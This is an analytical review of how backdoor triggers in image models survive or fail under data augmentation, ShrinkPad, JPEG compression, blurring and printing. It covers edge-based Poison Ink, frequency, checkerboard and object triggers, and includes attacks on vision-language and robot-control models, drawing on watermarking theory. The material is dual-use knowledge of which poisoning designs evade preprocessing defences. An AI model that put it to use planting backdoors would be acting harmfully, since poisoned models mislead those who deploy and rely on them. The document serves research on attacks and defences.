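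In *BackdoorBench*, a CIFAR-10 network trained with a patch in the top left corner also responded to one in the top right corner, but not to one at the bottom. Random left-right flips during training would produce this pattern and may explain it. The effect did not appear on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, so this explanation would require the two networks to have been trained differently. *BackdoorBench* does not test the explanation.

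Two attack papers from 2025 show how much a trigger's survival under augmentation depends on its design. *A Robust Attack* (2025) reports that after random combinations of augmentations on CIFAR-10, the success rates of BadNets and two triggers that cover the whole image settled near 20%, while that of a trigger designed to tolerate displacement stayed near 75%. *SFIBA* (2025), whose triggers occupy different regions of an image for different target labels, found that augmentation barely affected its attack's success, including on ImageNet. Each paper evaluates an attack it proposes, so the rankings deserve some caution, but both papers agree that augmentation can't serve as a general defence.

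### Larger images and newer tests

The original experiments used tiny images, two convolutional networks and only a few spatial transformations. Shrinking an image by four pixels removes an eighth of the width if the image is 32 pixels wide, but would hardly change a photograph 640 pixels wide. The effect therefore depends on the size of the movement relative to the trigger and to the variation in training.

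In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) repeated the location test on images of 640 by 640 pixels, using a detection transformer, a model that finds and labels objects in a picture. They trained it with a patch in the top left-hand corner, then tested the patch at 144 positions across the image, 50 pixels apart. For patches between 10 and 40 pixels wide, the average success rate was only about 4%.

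Larger patches tolerated more movement. Within an 80 by 80 pixel area around the training position, the average success rate rose from 12.8% for a 10-pixel patch to 51.3% for a 50-pixel patch. A patch trained at 50 pixels worked best at that size, with a success rate of up to 87%, and did noticeably worse when Liu and colleagues enlarged or shrank it. Training with several positions, sizes and viewing angles made the trigger work over much more of the image. Both parts of the 2020 result therefore hold for a newer kind of model and for images 20 times as wide.

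Tests of ShrinkPad itself have given much less consistent results. *REFINE* tested it with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on 50 classes from ImageNet, at 224 by 224 pixels. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) tested it on several small-image datasets, including GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The table compares the results for BadNets.

| Test | Success before | Success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
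|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 (VGG-19) | 100% | 1.6% | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| *REFINE*, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 13.4% | 91.2% | 84.5% |
| *REFINE*, ImageNet subset | 99.6% | 2.7% | 65.4% | 61.4% |
| Miah and Bi, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 49.5% | 95.0% | 69.9% |
| Miah and Bi, traffic signs | 93.7% | 16.2% | 94.7% | 9.1% |

The ImageNet result is reassuring about image size, at least for a fixed patch. Miah and Bi's results are much worse for the defender, perhaps partly because their patch was 6 by 6 pixels. After moving two pixels across and two down, a 6 by 6 patch still overlaps 44% of its old area, compared with 11% for a 3 by 3 patch. Patch size can't explain the loss of clean accuracy, which suggests that the shrinking was harsher or that the networks performed badly on images with black borders. On the traffic signs, a success rate of 16.2% means little because the network also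 misclassifies nine out of ten clean images.

Miah and Bi also compared ten simple transformations on 100 images. Shrinking each image to half its size and enlarging it again reduced the average attack success rate most, followed by blurring and sharpening. Neither method needs a black border. Miah and Bi then replaced the ordinary enlargement with a neural network that restores detail.

Disabling the trigger doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Ahlers and colleagues measured how often triggered images received their true label after ShrinkPad. For BadNets on a ResNet-type network, the figure rose from 5% to 67% on CIFAR-10, still well below the clean accuracy of 92%. On traffic signs it rose only from 4% to 27%. (Flipping would be a poor choice for traffic signs anyway, since it turns "keep left" into "keep right".)

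*REFINE* tested the attack that trains on transformed triggers. ShrinkPad reduced its success rate to 13.7% on CIFAR-10 and 56.7% on ImageNet, whereas Li and colleagues had found almost no reduction in the original experiments, possibly because the defence in *REFINE* went beyond the transformations used in training. On ImageNet, the attack still did far better than ordinary BadNets, and ShrinkPad didn't reduce clean accuracy at all. Training on shrunken, padded images should help the network recognise both clean pictures and triggers, so it is difficult for a defender to gain the benefit for clean pictures without also helping the attack.

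The BATT attack kept a 100% success rate under ShrinkPad on both datasets. Its trigger is a transformation of the whole image, such as a rotation, rather than an added pattern. Shrinking and padding a rotated image doesn't change the angle of rotation.

### Printed and photographed triggers

Photographing a printed trigger can shift, rescale and tilt it, even if no defender preprocesses the image. Li and colleagues printed CIFAR-10 images containing the patch and photographed them from near and far. The ordinary BadNets network gave the photographs their true labels, while the network trained on transformed triggers classified all of them as "deer", the attacker's label. That network also classified photographs of scenes unlike anything in CIFAR-10 as "deer". These few selected pictures show that such a trigger can survive printing and photography, but not how often it does.

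*BadCLIP++* (2026) later tested more conditions on models that learn to match images with text. It used photographs of stickers taken at different angles, at different distances and in different lighting, with some stickers bent or partly covered. BadNets became much less effective when the sticker was at an angle or off-centre, while the paper's own trigger, which resembles a QR code, remained effective. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that making a trigger harder to see often makes it more fragile under physical changes or heavy augmentation.

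*CIS-BA* (2025) reports some of the strongest results outside the laboratory. Its triggers depend on the spatial relationships between objects in a scene, and it tested them on video with two versions of the object detector YOLO. The success rate was close to 100% in four videos with varied lighting, angles and distances, and about 5% lower in two videos with more extreme angles and distances. The paper attributes this to the spatial trigger and says the attack needed no extra data collection or retraining to handle different scenes. If so, the method is closer to the symmetric trigger than to the transformed patches, because much of the invariance comes from the choice of signal. Six videos are too few to tell whether the spatial trigger or the particular scenes and objects explain the results.

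## Does tying a trigger to an image's edges explain why it survives?

A trigger that follows the outlines in a photograph should stay in the right place when software rotates, shrinks or crops the picture, because the outlines move with the content. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built such a trigger in *Poison Ink* and called it "inherently robust to data transformations". It survived well in their tests, but much of that result comes from training the network that hides the trigger, and usually the classifier too, on distorted images.

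### Colouring the edges

Most triggers are unrelated to the image that contains them, and Zhang and colleagues blamed this for their fragility. The classifier learns one pattern, and rotating or shrinking the image changes that pattern. *SFIBA* reports that shifting an invisible trigger at test time practically eliminated the backdoor's effect.

Poison Ink starts with a standard edge detector, which picks out the pixels where brightness changes sharply. Software fills those pixels with a single colour, which stands for the attacker's label, and leaves the rest blank. If $\mathcal{E}(x)$ is the edge map of the image $x$ and $C$ is the colour, the pattern is

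$$p = \mathcal{E}(x) \otimes C$$

Each image therefore has its own pattern, but the colour is always the same.

A coloured outline on a photograph would be obvious, so a neural network, the injection network, combines the two into an image that looks almost the same as the original photograph. During its training, a second network tries to recover the outline from the result, and to recover nothing from unmarked photographs. An "interference layer" between the two networks randomly crops, resizes, flips and rotates the image, which forces the injection network to hide the outline in a way that can still be recovered afterwards. The classifier under attack doesn't use the second network and has to learn the trigger from the finished images alone.

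On photographs from ImageNet, the average PSNR was 41.6 decibels, a typical change of about two brightness levels out of 255. Thirty volunteers who compared pairs of clean and poisoned images mistook the poisoned one for the clean one 53% of the time, close to chance. Different colours can also stand for different labels. On CIFAR-10, using ten colours, one for each class, worked about as well as using a single colour. In watermarking terms, ten colours give a payload of roughly 3.3 bits.

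The argument for robustness depends on a property of edge detection. For a transformation $T$ such as a rotation, finding the edges afterwards gives nearly the same result as finding them first and transforming the edge map:

$$\mathcal{E}(T(x)) \approx T(\mathcal{E}(x))$$

When an image is mirrored, the edges a detector finds in it are essentially the same as the mirrored lines of the hidden trigger. The match is worse when the image is shrunk, because a typical detector compares pixels only with their close neighbours. It therefore draws lines of about the same width at any image size, while shrinking makes the lines already hidden in the image thinner.

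A convolutional classifier applies the same small filters at every position, so it could learn a cue such as a slight tint along edges and respond to it wherever it occurs, without computing an edge map. It would not have to find particular corners again, which was the main difficulty for the watermarks that Bas and colleagues and their successors placed between feature points. Poison Ink also leaves the edges where they are, unlike the warping watermarks.

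### Survival with and without edges

Zhang and colleagues compared Poison Ink with six other triggers on 100 classes from ImageNet, at 224 by 224 pixels. BadNets again stamps a patch on the image, Blend overlays a second picture, SIG adds sine-wave stripes, and Refool imitates a reflection in glass. SPM adds a faint checkerboard-like pattern, and LSB changes the lowest bits of the pixels. The table gives each trigger's PSNR in decibels, followed by attack success rates.

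| Trigger | PSNR | Untouched | Shrunk and padded | Rotated by 15 degrees | Cropped and resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 27.0 | 100% | 31.5% | 6.1% | 55.3% |
| Blend | 19.2 | 100% | 96.4% | 69.7% | 89.5% |
| SIG | 25.1 | 100% | 51.8% | 54.2% | 68.9% |
| Refool | 16.6 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| SPM | 38.7 | 99.9% | 53.9% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| LSB | 51.1 | 97.3% | 11.1% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
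| Poison Ink | 41.6 | 98.5% | 98.2% | 96.1% | 96.1% |

With 100 classes, a success rate of about 1% means that the trigger has no effect, because a network without a backdoor would score about that much if the test images included some from the attacker's chosen class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the equivalent rate is about 10%.

LSB's failure is expected from watermarking research, because rotating or resizing an image recalculates its pixel values and scrambles the lowest bits. Refool's trigger doesn't follow edges but survived almost as well as Poison Ink's, so a strong pattern that covers the whole image doesn't need them. However, Refool's squared change to the image was about 300 times larger, and all the volunteers' judgements went against it. SIG's stripes, which are also easy to see, had a higher average success rate than Poison Ink on CIFAR-10 (99.4% against 93.5%).

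The remaining question is how such a faint trigger survived. SPM made about twice as large a squared change as Poison Ink, yet had no effect after a rotation or a crop. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of edges, because SPM also lacked a network trained to make its pattern withstand distortion.

A classifier apparently needs more examples to learn a faint trigger. When Zhang and colleagues used only a tenth as many poisoned images on CIFAR-10, Poison Ink's average success rate fell to 10.5%, while SIG's was still 98.8%.

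### Removing the help from training

Zhang and colleagues also trained every classifier in the ImageNet table on transformed triggers, using the method Li and colleagues introduced in 2020. They did this to make the comparison fair, although they assumed elsewhere that the attacker can't control training. The table therefore doesn't show how well any of the triggers would survive without this advantage.

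They also reported results without it for two triggers on CIFAR-10, Poison Ink and FTrojan. FTrojan, from *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021), alters selected frequencies across the whole image, regardless of where the edges are. The two triggers are similarly faint, with PSNRs of 43.0 decibels for Poison Ink and 41.1 for FTrojan.

| Trigger and training | Shrunk and padded | Rotated by 15 degrees | Cropped and resized | Reported average |
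|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Ink, ordinary training | 39.8% | 96.2% | 82.4% | 83.7% |
| FTrojan, ordinary training | 10.0% | 78.0% | 9.6% | 59.5% |
| Poison Ink, transformed triggers | 83.1% | 96.9% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| FTrojan, transformed triggers | 99.1% | 97.6% | 99.5% | 98.2% |

Untouched and flipped images, on which both triggers succeeded at least 97% of the time, raise all four averages. Over the other three conditions, Poison Ink averaged 73% and FTrojan 33% with ordinary training. With transformed triggers, Poison Ink averaged 89% and FTrojan 99%.

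The best evidence for Poison Ink comes from the results with ordinary training, where it still succeeded 82.4% of the time after cropping and resizing, while FTrojan had no effect. Something in Poison Ink's design clearly helps, but it combines edges with an injection network trained on distortions. FTrojan has neither, so this comparison can't show how much the edges contribute.

FTrojan's recovery is harder to explain if edges are the main cause. Training on transformed triggers raised its success on shrunken images from chance level to 99.1%, and it overtook Poison Ink. A faint trigger can therefore survive these operations without any connection to edges, at least on small images, if the classifier was trained on transformed versions of it. Poison Ink's success fell to 39.8% after shrinking, so "inherently robust" is too strong a description of it.

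A black border alone was not enough to trigger the backdoor. In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images that had been shrunk and padded was between 84% and 90%. Li and colleagues had guarded in their own tests against the possibility that the borders had themselves become triggers.

### Why the patch did not recover

The results for patches look inconsistent with the earlier study. When Li and colleagues trained on transformed triggers, their patch succeeded every time, even on images shrunk by four pixels. Zhang and colleagues supposedly used the same kind of training, but their patch succeeded only 22.0% of the time after shrinking on CIFAR-10 and 31.5% on ImageNet.

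Li and colleagues got that result by testing with the same flips and range of shrinking as in training, so their tests matched training more closely than Zhang and colleagues' did. Zhang and colleagues also tested rotation and cropping, and some of their distortions may have been stronger than any used to train the classifier.

A network may also learn to handle some transformations and not others. Zhang and colleagues found that SPM's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 68% after rotation but only about 9% after shrinking or cropping. They called this overfitting and suggested that the training had concentrated on rotation. The patch shows a milder form of this pattern, with success rates of 77% after rotation, 40% after cropping and 22% after shrinking.

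Li and colleagues also poisoned a share of the training images two and a half times as large, which gave the network more examples of each variant. They also never cropped the images in their tests. Cropping can remove a patch completely but always leaves part of a trigger that covers the whole image. Cropping can't explain the failure after shrinking, because shrinking and padding keeps the entire image. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

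### Taking Poison Ink apart

Zhang and colleagues ran further tests on CIFAR-10 to justify their design. In one, they replaced the coloured edges with a single picture used for every image and hid it with the same kind of injection network. The attack succeeded only 13.4% of the time on untouched images, barely above chance.

This failure is surprising, because classifiers easily learn fixed patterns such as SIG's stripes. Perhaps the injection network hides the fixed picture differently in each photograph, so the classifier has no consistent change to recognise. The test shows that the edges help the classifier learn a trigger hidden in this way. It can't show whether they also help the trigger survive distortion, because the fixed trigger fails even before software distorts the images.

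Another test kept the edges but left out the interference layer, so the injection network trained without distortions. The trigger succeeded 99.95% of the time on untouched images but only 43.73% after resizing. This is the most direct evidence that edges alone are not enough to protect the trigger. They may still have contributed, since 43.73% is well above chance, but there was no equally faint trigger without edges for comparison.

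Zhang and colleagues also considered a defender who knows that the trigger follows edges. They ran an edge detector on the poisoned images and replaced the pixels it found with the corresponding pixels from the clean originals, which no real defender would have. This should have removed a trigger that lay entirely on the edges, but the attack's success rate was still 66.4%. With three other edge detectors, it was between 65.6% and 74.6%.

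Much of the hidden signal must therefore lie outside the pixels that the detectors marked as edges. This is plausible because the injection network was trained to make the outline recoverable and to change the picture as little as possible, but not to keep its changes on the outline. The signal could still lie just beside the edges and move with them, so the result doesn't refute the idea that the trigger is tied to the image's structure. It does mean that the edges describe the picture the network hides better than they describe the hidden signal's location.

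The trigger's signal is also spread widely across the image. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the region that most influenced the classifier's decision with clean pixels, the trigger still succeeded 98.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98.0% on ImageNet. Spread-spectrum watermarks have similar redundancy without using edges.

The next table groups the CIFAR-10 evidence by possible cause. The paper does not state how the classifier was trained in the last two tests.

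| Version | Edges | Hiding network trained on distortions | Classifier trained on transformed triggers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Ink | Yes | Yes | Yes | 83.1% after shrinking and padding |
| Poison Ink | Yes | Yes | No | 39.8% after shrinking and padding |
| FTrojan | No | No hiding network | Yes | 99.1% after shrinking and padding |
| FTrojan | No | No hiding network | No | 10.0% after shrinking and padding |
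| Poison Ink without the interference layer | Yes | No | Not stated | 43.7% after resizing |
| Fixed picture instead of edges | No | Yes | Not stated | 13.4% untouched |

The clearest comparisons are between the two Poison Ink rows and between the two FTrojan rows, since only the classifier's training changes within each pair. Isolating the effect of edges would require a comparison the table doesn't include, with an equally faint pattern that is not tied to the image's edges, that the classifier can learn, and that is hidden by a network trained under the same distortions.

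### A watermark built the same way

Poison Ink grew out of a watermark by largely the same researchers, and the tests of that watermark come closer to isolating the effect of the edges. In *Exploring Structure Consistency for Deep Model Watermarking*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) wanted to protect networks that process images, such as one that removes rain from photographs. The owner hides a watermark in every image the network produces. If someone trains a copy of the network on those images, the copy learns to add the watermark too, and the owner can find it in the copy's images.

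An earlier version of this method hid the same picture in every output. It failed if the copier randomly rotated, cropped or resized the training images. Suppose $a_i$ is an input, $b_i$ is the correct output and $\delta$ is the watermark. After a random transformation $T_i$, and treating it as linear, the copy has to learn

$$T_i(a_i) \;\to\; T_i(b_i) + T_i(\delta)$$

The training code applies a different transformation to each image, and the copy receives no information about which one was used. The copy therefore can't predict where the watermark will be, so it learns to leave the watermark out as noise. If the watermark instead follows the edges of $b_i$, the copy can predict its position from the image itself.

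The experiments support this argument. When the copier transformed the training images, the owner never recovered the watermark that was the same in every picture. Repeating a small pattern across the picture did not work either, even with training on transformed images. The owner could recover the edge-based watermark in 95% to 99% of images for all but one type of copy tested, and in 57% for the other.

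But Zhang and colleagues also had to train the edge-based watermark's extractor on the outputs of a simulated copy. When they skipped this stage, recovery fell to between 0% and 2% in every test with transformed images. Edges seem to have been necessary in this system but far from enough on their own.

The comparison is still imperfect because attempts to add simulated distortions to the older method failed, so the two watermarks did not have the same training. Edges also matter more for this task than they would for a backdoor, because a copied network has to draw the watermark in the right place in a new picture, while a classifier only has to detect that a trigger is present. This may be why FTrojan could recover without edges when the older watermark could not.

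### Blurring and compression

A faint tint along an object's edges may not survive processing, even if the edges themselves do. Zhang and colleagues list as an advantage that edges are high-frequency components of an image, where changes are harder to notice. But blurring and shrinking remove high frequencies first, which puts the trigger at risk.

The results on small images fit this concern. A slight blur, which mixes each pixel with its neighbours, cut Poison Ink's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.9% to 40.6%, close to its rate after shrinking without help from training. On the larger ImageNet pictures, the success rate after the same blur was 90.4%. Three pixels span nearly a tenth of a CIFAR-10 image's width but little more than a hundredth of the width of a 224-pixel-wide picture. The blur was still a poor defence on CIFAR-10 because it lowered clean accuracy from 92.9% to 52.5%.

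Random noise did less damage to the trigger, leaving success rates of 88.4% on ImageNet and 89.5% on CIFAR-10, although it lowered clean accuracy to about 55% on both. As with the patches in the previous section, the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell well before its response to the trigger did.

Zhang and colleagues did not test JPEG compression, the operation a photograph is most likely to go through. There are reasons to expect it to weaken the trigger. JPEG rounds fine colour detail especially coarsely, and Li, Chen and Chen found that many invisible triggers depend on high frequencies, because removing these from poisoned test images sharply lowered the attacks' success. Measured by squared error, Telegram's recompression changes a picture about three and a half times as much as Poison Ink does.

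Edges might also protect a trigger from compression, for a reason unrelated to their movement with the picture. Blocks of pixels that contain strong edges have larger frequency coefficients than smooth blocks, and small changes survive rounding better in large coefficients. Only a test could show which effect is larger.

More recent comparisons have not filled this gap. Miah and Bi's preliminary 2026 study tested JPEG compression and nine other transformations on BadNets, Blend, WaNet, SIG and BppAttack, but not on Poison Ink. The evidence for Poison Ink still comes mainly from its creators' experiments, which used convolutional networks from before 2021.

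### Later triggers based on texture, regions and objects

Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, instead used edges to adjust the strength of a trigger for models that describe pictures or answer questions about them. They started with the same faint texture for every image and made it weak in smooth pictures and stronger overall in detailed ones. In detailed pictures, its strength also varies with local changes in brightness, so most of it falls where edges and fine detail can hide it. Watermark designers have used this effect, called contrast masking, to hide marks since the 1990s. Because the edges control the trigger's strength but not its position, this design gives no reason to expect better survival after a rotation or a crop.

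*ConSeg* (2025) tied its trigger to the content of the image. It attacked models that label every region of a picture, and placed the trigger on a particular kind of region during training. But at test time the trigger also worked in completely different positions and on kinds of region where it had not been placed in training. Moving it raised the success rate in some cases, though only two test images could be used for the largest shift, 230 pixels. Placing the trigger according to the image's content evidently did not make the model depend on that position.

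Other researchers have used whole objects as triggers. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) added a red flower to photographs of dogs. Of the triggers it compared, the flower held up best overall under digital distortions, while compression and noise stopped almost all the invisible ones from working. An object that looks natural in the scene can be large without raising suspicion, so the attacker can change the picture far more than Poison Ink does.

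*Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) reports a similar result for models that control robots. Its object-based trigger kept a success rate of at least 87% under heavy JPEG compression and added noise, which the paper attributes to "robust semantic features". *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) gives a similar explanation for a trigger built on a prominent feature of the training images. That trigger succeeded almost every time on CIFAR-10 under all the preprocessing defences tested, while transformations weakened BadNets and compression defeated SIG. Neither explanation separates the feature's meaning from its size or strength, so a trigger such as a large red flower could survive because of any of these.

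Objects still look different from different angles, so training matters for them too. Liu and colleagues used a mug as a trigger for their object detector. They photographed it from all around and added it to images at many sizes so the model would learn to recognise it from any side.

Training on distortions can also make a faint trigger more durable without tying it to edges or objects. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) found that a simple visible trigger for vision-language models withstood shrinking and padding, but a nearly invisible trigger made of optimised noise was sensitive to them. The paper addressed this by optimising the noise over many random transformations, much as Poison Ink does with its interference layer.

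*INK* (2023) compared several attacks under four kinds of augmentation and found that two trained with augmentations were more robust overall than two others. But a distortion missing from that training could still do serious damage, as added noise did to one of the two more robust attacks.

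## Do frequency, colour and warping triggers behave like the matching watermarks?

Besides edges, watermark designers have hidden signals in frequency coefficients, colour and slight warping of the image, and attackers have built triggers on all three. Watermarking research gives a fairly definite prediction for each kind of trigger. These predictions are mostly right about what compression and blurring destroy. They are less reliable about geometric changes, because a network can learn to recognise a trigger in many positions, and least reliable for warping triggers.

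### Stripes

The simplest frequency trigger is a single wave. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) describes the trigger that Barni and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a fringe pattern, meaning parallel light and dark stripes. This is the SIG trigger from the previous section. For $f$ stripes across an image of width $W$, the added brightness at horizontal position $x$ is

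$$\delta(x) = A \sin\frac{2\pi f x}{W}$$

A watermark designer would expect broad stripes to survive blurring and compression, which preserve low frequencies, and cropping, which always leaves some of the stripes. Mirroring the image swaps this wave's peaks and troughs, so a correlation detector would give the negative of its normal score, while a detector that measures Fourier magnitudes would give the same score. Rotation should defeat both detectors if they check for stripes in only one direction. With ten stripes across the image, rotating it by 15 degrees leaves only about a tenth of the correlation.

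On CIFAR-10, the stripes did far better than a correlation detector would. Zhang and colleagues measured success rates of 99.95% after flipping, 99.8% after a 15-degree rotation, and 97.6% after cropping and resizing. They had trained their classifiers on transformed triggers, which included many versions of the stripes. On ImageNet, the same kind of training gave only 54% after the 15-degree rotation. A rotation turns the stripes by the same angle in an image of any size, so the geometry of the wave doesn't explain the difference between the datasets.

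The prediction about compression is also less certain than it looks. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off* reported that compression defeated SIG, whose broad, strong stripes should have survived it.

### Frequency triggers in stored images

FTrojan is closer to an early frequency watermark. It separates brightness from colour, divides the image into blocks, and changes some middle and high frequencies in every block. JPEG rounds these frequencies most coarsely, so, judging by watermarking, the trigger should fail unless the changes are large compared with the rounding steps.

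The 2026 experiments by Li, Chen and Chen confirm this for a wide range of codecs (compression methods). The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 classifier. The last three codecs are neural networks. BppAttack coarsens an image's colours, and WaNet warps the image slightly.

| Codec | FTrojan | BppAttack | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 10.8% | 43.9% | 73.3% |
| JPEG 2000 | 12.4% | 48.3% | 75.1% |
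| BPG | 13.1% | 45.0% | 77.0% |
| Mbt-2018 | 12.5% | 44.2% | 77.6% |
| Cheng-2020 | 11.9% | 43.7% | 77.3% |
| ELIC | 12.6% | 46.7% | 78.3% |

Changing the codec made little difference, even though JPEG uses a block transform, JPEG 2000 uses wavelets, and the neural codecs learn their own representation. All of them save space by discarding fine detail. Changing the classifier mattered much more. WaNet's success rate fell to 16.7% on MobileNetV2, as described earlier. With the Mbt-2018 codec, it was 51.3% on a variant of ResNet-18 and 28.1% on SENet.

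FTrojan did somewhat better on the other two datasets, at about 31% on both traffic signs and celebrity faces. The result for faces may mean little, because one of the eight classes contains 28% of the images, and a network without a backdoor could score nearly as high if that class was the target. The traffic sign dataset has many more classes, so the result there suggests that part of the trigger survived.

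Compression at these levels is ordinary. JPEG used about 1.9 bits per pixel on the traffic signs, compared with 24 in an uncompressed image. Li, Chen and Chen found that stronger compression lowered success rates further. They also recompressed traffic-sign images in which FTrojan had survived a first compression with the attacker's help. Its success rate fell from 89.3% to 25.6% at JPEG quality 90, 17.9% at quality 75 and 10.8% at quality 50.

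Li, Chen and Chen blame the triggers' dependence on high frequencies, which hide a trigger from viewers but are also what compression discards.

Two other attacks failed for a different reason. Their triggers are the traces that compression leaves in an image, which distinguish poisoned images from uncompressed clean ones. Once the clean images were also compressed, they carried similar traces, and the attacks' success rates on CIFAR-10 were only 23% and 27%.

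Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* that compressing only the test image can be enough to disable a trigger. On CIFAR-10, a trigger made of random noise succeeded every time before compression but at most 6.6% of the time after JPEG, JPEG 2000 or WebP compression. A trigger made of the word "TEST" still succeeded about 86% of the time. On larger photographs of faces, the noise succeeded between 11% and 15% of the time after compression, and the word at least 95% of the time. A watermark designer would expect this result, because random noise has much of its energy in fine detail, whereas lettering has broad strokes and strong contrast.

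Attackers who control how the images are encoded or how the model is trained can restore most of a trigger's survival.

### The finest possible pattern

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, chose a trigger at the opposite extreme from broad stripes. It makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker, like the squares of a chessboard, which is the highest frequency an image can hold. They wanted a pattern that differs as much as possible from the natural variation between photographs. If $\delta$ is the pattern, $\alpha$ its strength and $\Sigma_x$ the covariance of pixel values in ordinary images, they measured this difference by

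$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma_x^{-1}\delta$$

The inverse $\Sigma_x^{-1}$ gives the most weight to patterns that photographs rarely contain. If image statistics are the same everywhere in the image, the expression is proportional to the sum of $\Phi_w/\Phi_x$ over all frequencies, where $\Phi_w$ and $\Phi_x$ are the power of the mark and the cover. This sum is largest when all the mark's power is at the frequency where the cover is weakest.

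Su and Girod's power-spectrum condition implies nearly the opposite, because a pattern that stands out from photographs is easy for a classifier to learn but also easy for a filter to separate from them. In their problem with two frequencies, the cover has power 1,000 at the low frequency and 1 at the high one, and the mark has power 2. Putting the whole mark at the high frequency makes the ratio of mark to cover 2, a thousand times the ratio at the low frequency. But an adversary could then estimate and remove about two thirds of the mark, compared with 0.2% at the low frequency.

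The experiments show both effects. With equally faint triggers and equally few poisoned images, the finest checkerboard succeeded 95.7% of the time on untouched CIFAR-10 images, compared with 33.9% for a checkerboard with squares two pixels wide and 0.4% for the SIG stripes. But the finest checkerboard failed under moderate compression, as this table of success rates shows. The table's other dataset consists of 100 ImageNet classes.

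| JPEG quality | Fine, CIFAR-10 | Coarse, CIFAR-10 | Fine, ImageNet | Coarse, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 20.7% |
| 75 | 0.8% | 23.9% | 0.2% | 31.6% |
| 85 | 0.6% | 47.5% | 0.2% | 40.8% |
| 95 | 44.8% | 52.8% | 53.7% | 50.1% |

Doubling the strength of the fine trigger in the CIFAR-10 test images left its success rate below 1% at JPEG qualities 50 to 85. That range includes WordPress's default of 82 but not img2dataset's default of 95, so a dataset processed only by img2dataset might keep enough of the pattern for the trigger to work.

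The coarse version lasted longer, but besides changing the frequency, Yang and colleagues used five times as many poisoned images for it on CIFAR-10 and a quarter more on ImageNet. They got their highest figures for it, such as 94.6% at quality 75 on CIFAR-10, with a trigger twice as strong at test time as in training.

Filters test the watermarking prediction more exactly. Averaging three neighbouring pixels of an alternating pattern leaves a third of its strength, because two of the three cancel. A 3 by 3 average does this in both directions, leaving a ninth. The same kind of calculation gives the share that remains after each filter Yang and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10.

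| Filter | Fine pattern left | Success rate | Coarse pattern left | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak blur | 33% | 96.0% | 62% | 43.5% |
| 3 by 3 average | 11% | 65.1% | 11% | 23.9% |
| Strong blur | 8% | 0.9% | 13% | 51.3% |
| 5 by 5 average | 4% | 1.2% | 4% | 15.3% |
| Moderate blur | 1% | 0.7% | 20% | 70.8% |

With the fine pattern, the backdoor worked when at least a ninth of the trigger remained and failed when less did. The "strong" blur does less damage than the "moderate" one because its three weights are nearly equal, so they cancel less completely. The calculation also explains why using the coarse pattern didn't help against the 3 by 3 average, which weakens both patterns equally. It doesn't explain why the coarse trigger did worse after the weak blur than after the moderate one, since the weak blur left three times as much of it.

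The backdoor's failure under JPEG is harder to explain this way. The fine checkerboard changed each pixel by about ten brightness levels, which adds about 66 to the finest coefficient in every block. In the JPEG standard's example table, the rounding step for that coefficient is 99 at quality 50 and about 30 at quality 85. The coefficient holds two thirds of the pattern's energy, and 66 is more than half of either step, so rounding should leave most of the coefficient's share of the trigger in place.

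The failure may therefore have happened during training. Clean accuracy was still 89.7% at quality 50, which suggests that Yang and colleagues compressed the training images too. JPEG would have left the pattern strong in the middle of each block and weak at its borders, and a few poisoned images may not have been enough for the network to learn it. The rule that compression removes high frequencies correctly predicts the failure but doesn't explain it.

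A defender who knows the pattern can also measure how much of it an image contains and subtract that amount. This hardly changed clean accuracy, but the trigger still succeeded 50% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 53% on ImageNet. A correlation detector would have detected almost none of the pattern after the subtraction, so the network was evidently responding to something other than the image's overall correlation with the pattern.

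### Training without labels

Self-supervised learning, which trains a network on images without labels, is a harder test for a trigger. In contrastive learning, a common form, the network learns to represent two random variations of each image similarly. The variations are severe, typically combining a random crop, a flip, altered colours and sometimes conversion to greyscale.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, used a trigger that strengthens selected frequencies in an image's colour channels. They added it only to images of the class they wanted the model to predict. Suppose that the network represents a triggered image as a mixture of the photograph $x$ and the trigger $r$, in the proportions $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. If $f$ is the network's representation and a plus sign marks the second variation, the similarity that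 training tries to increase is

$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^{\top}f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^{\top}f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)^{\top}f(r^+) + f(r)^{\top}f(x^+)\right]$$

The expression in square brackets grows when the trigger and the photograph have similar representations. Training therefore moves the trigger's representation towards the attacker's class without using labels, but only if the trigger survives in the varied images.

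A pattern that repeats across the whole picture should survive a crop better than a patch would. The table gives the range of success rates for each over three training methods.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating frequency pattern | 62–85% | 42–84% | 20–39% |
| Patch in a random place | 33–53% | 4–6% | 6–10% |
| Patch in a fixed corner | 11% | 1% | 1% |

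The corner patch did no better than chance, which is consistent with the earlier calculation for random crops. The randomly placed patch sometimes landed near the middle, where more crops include it.

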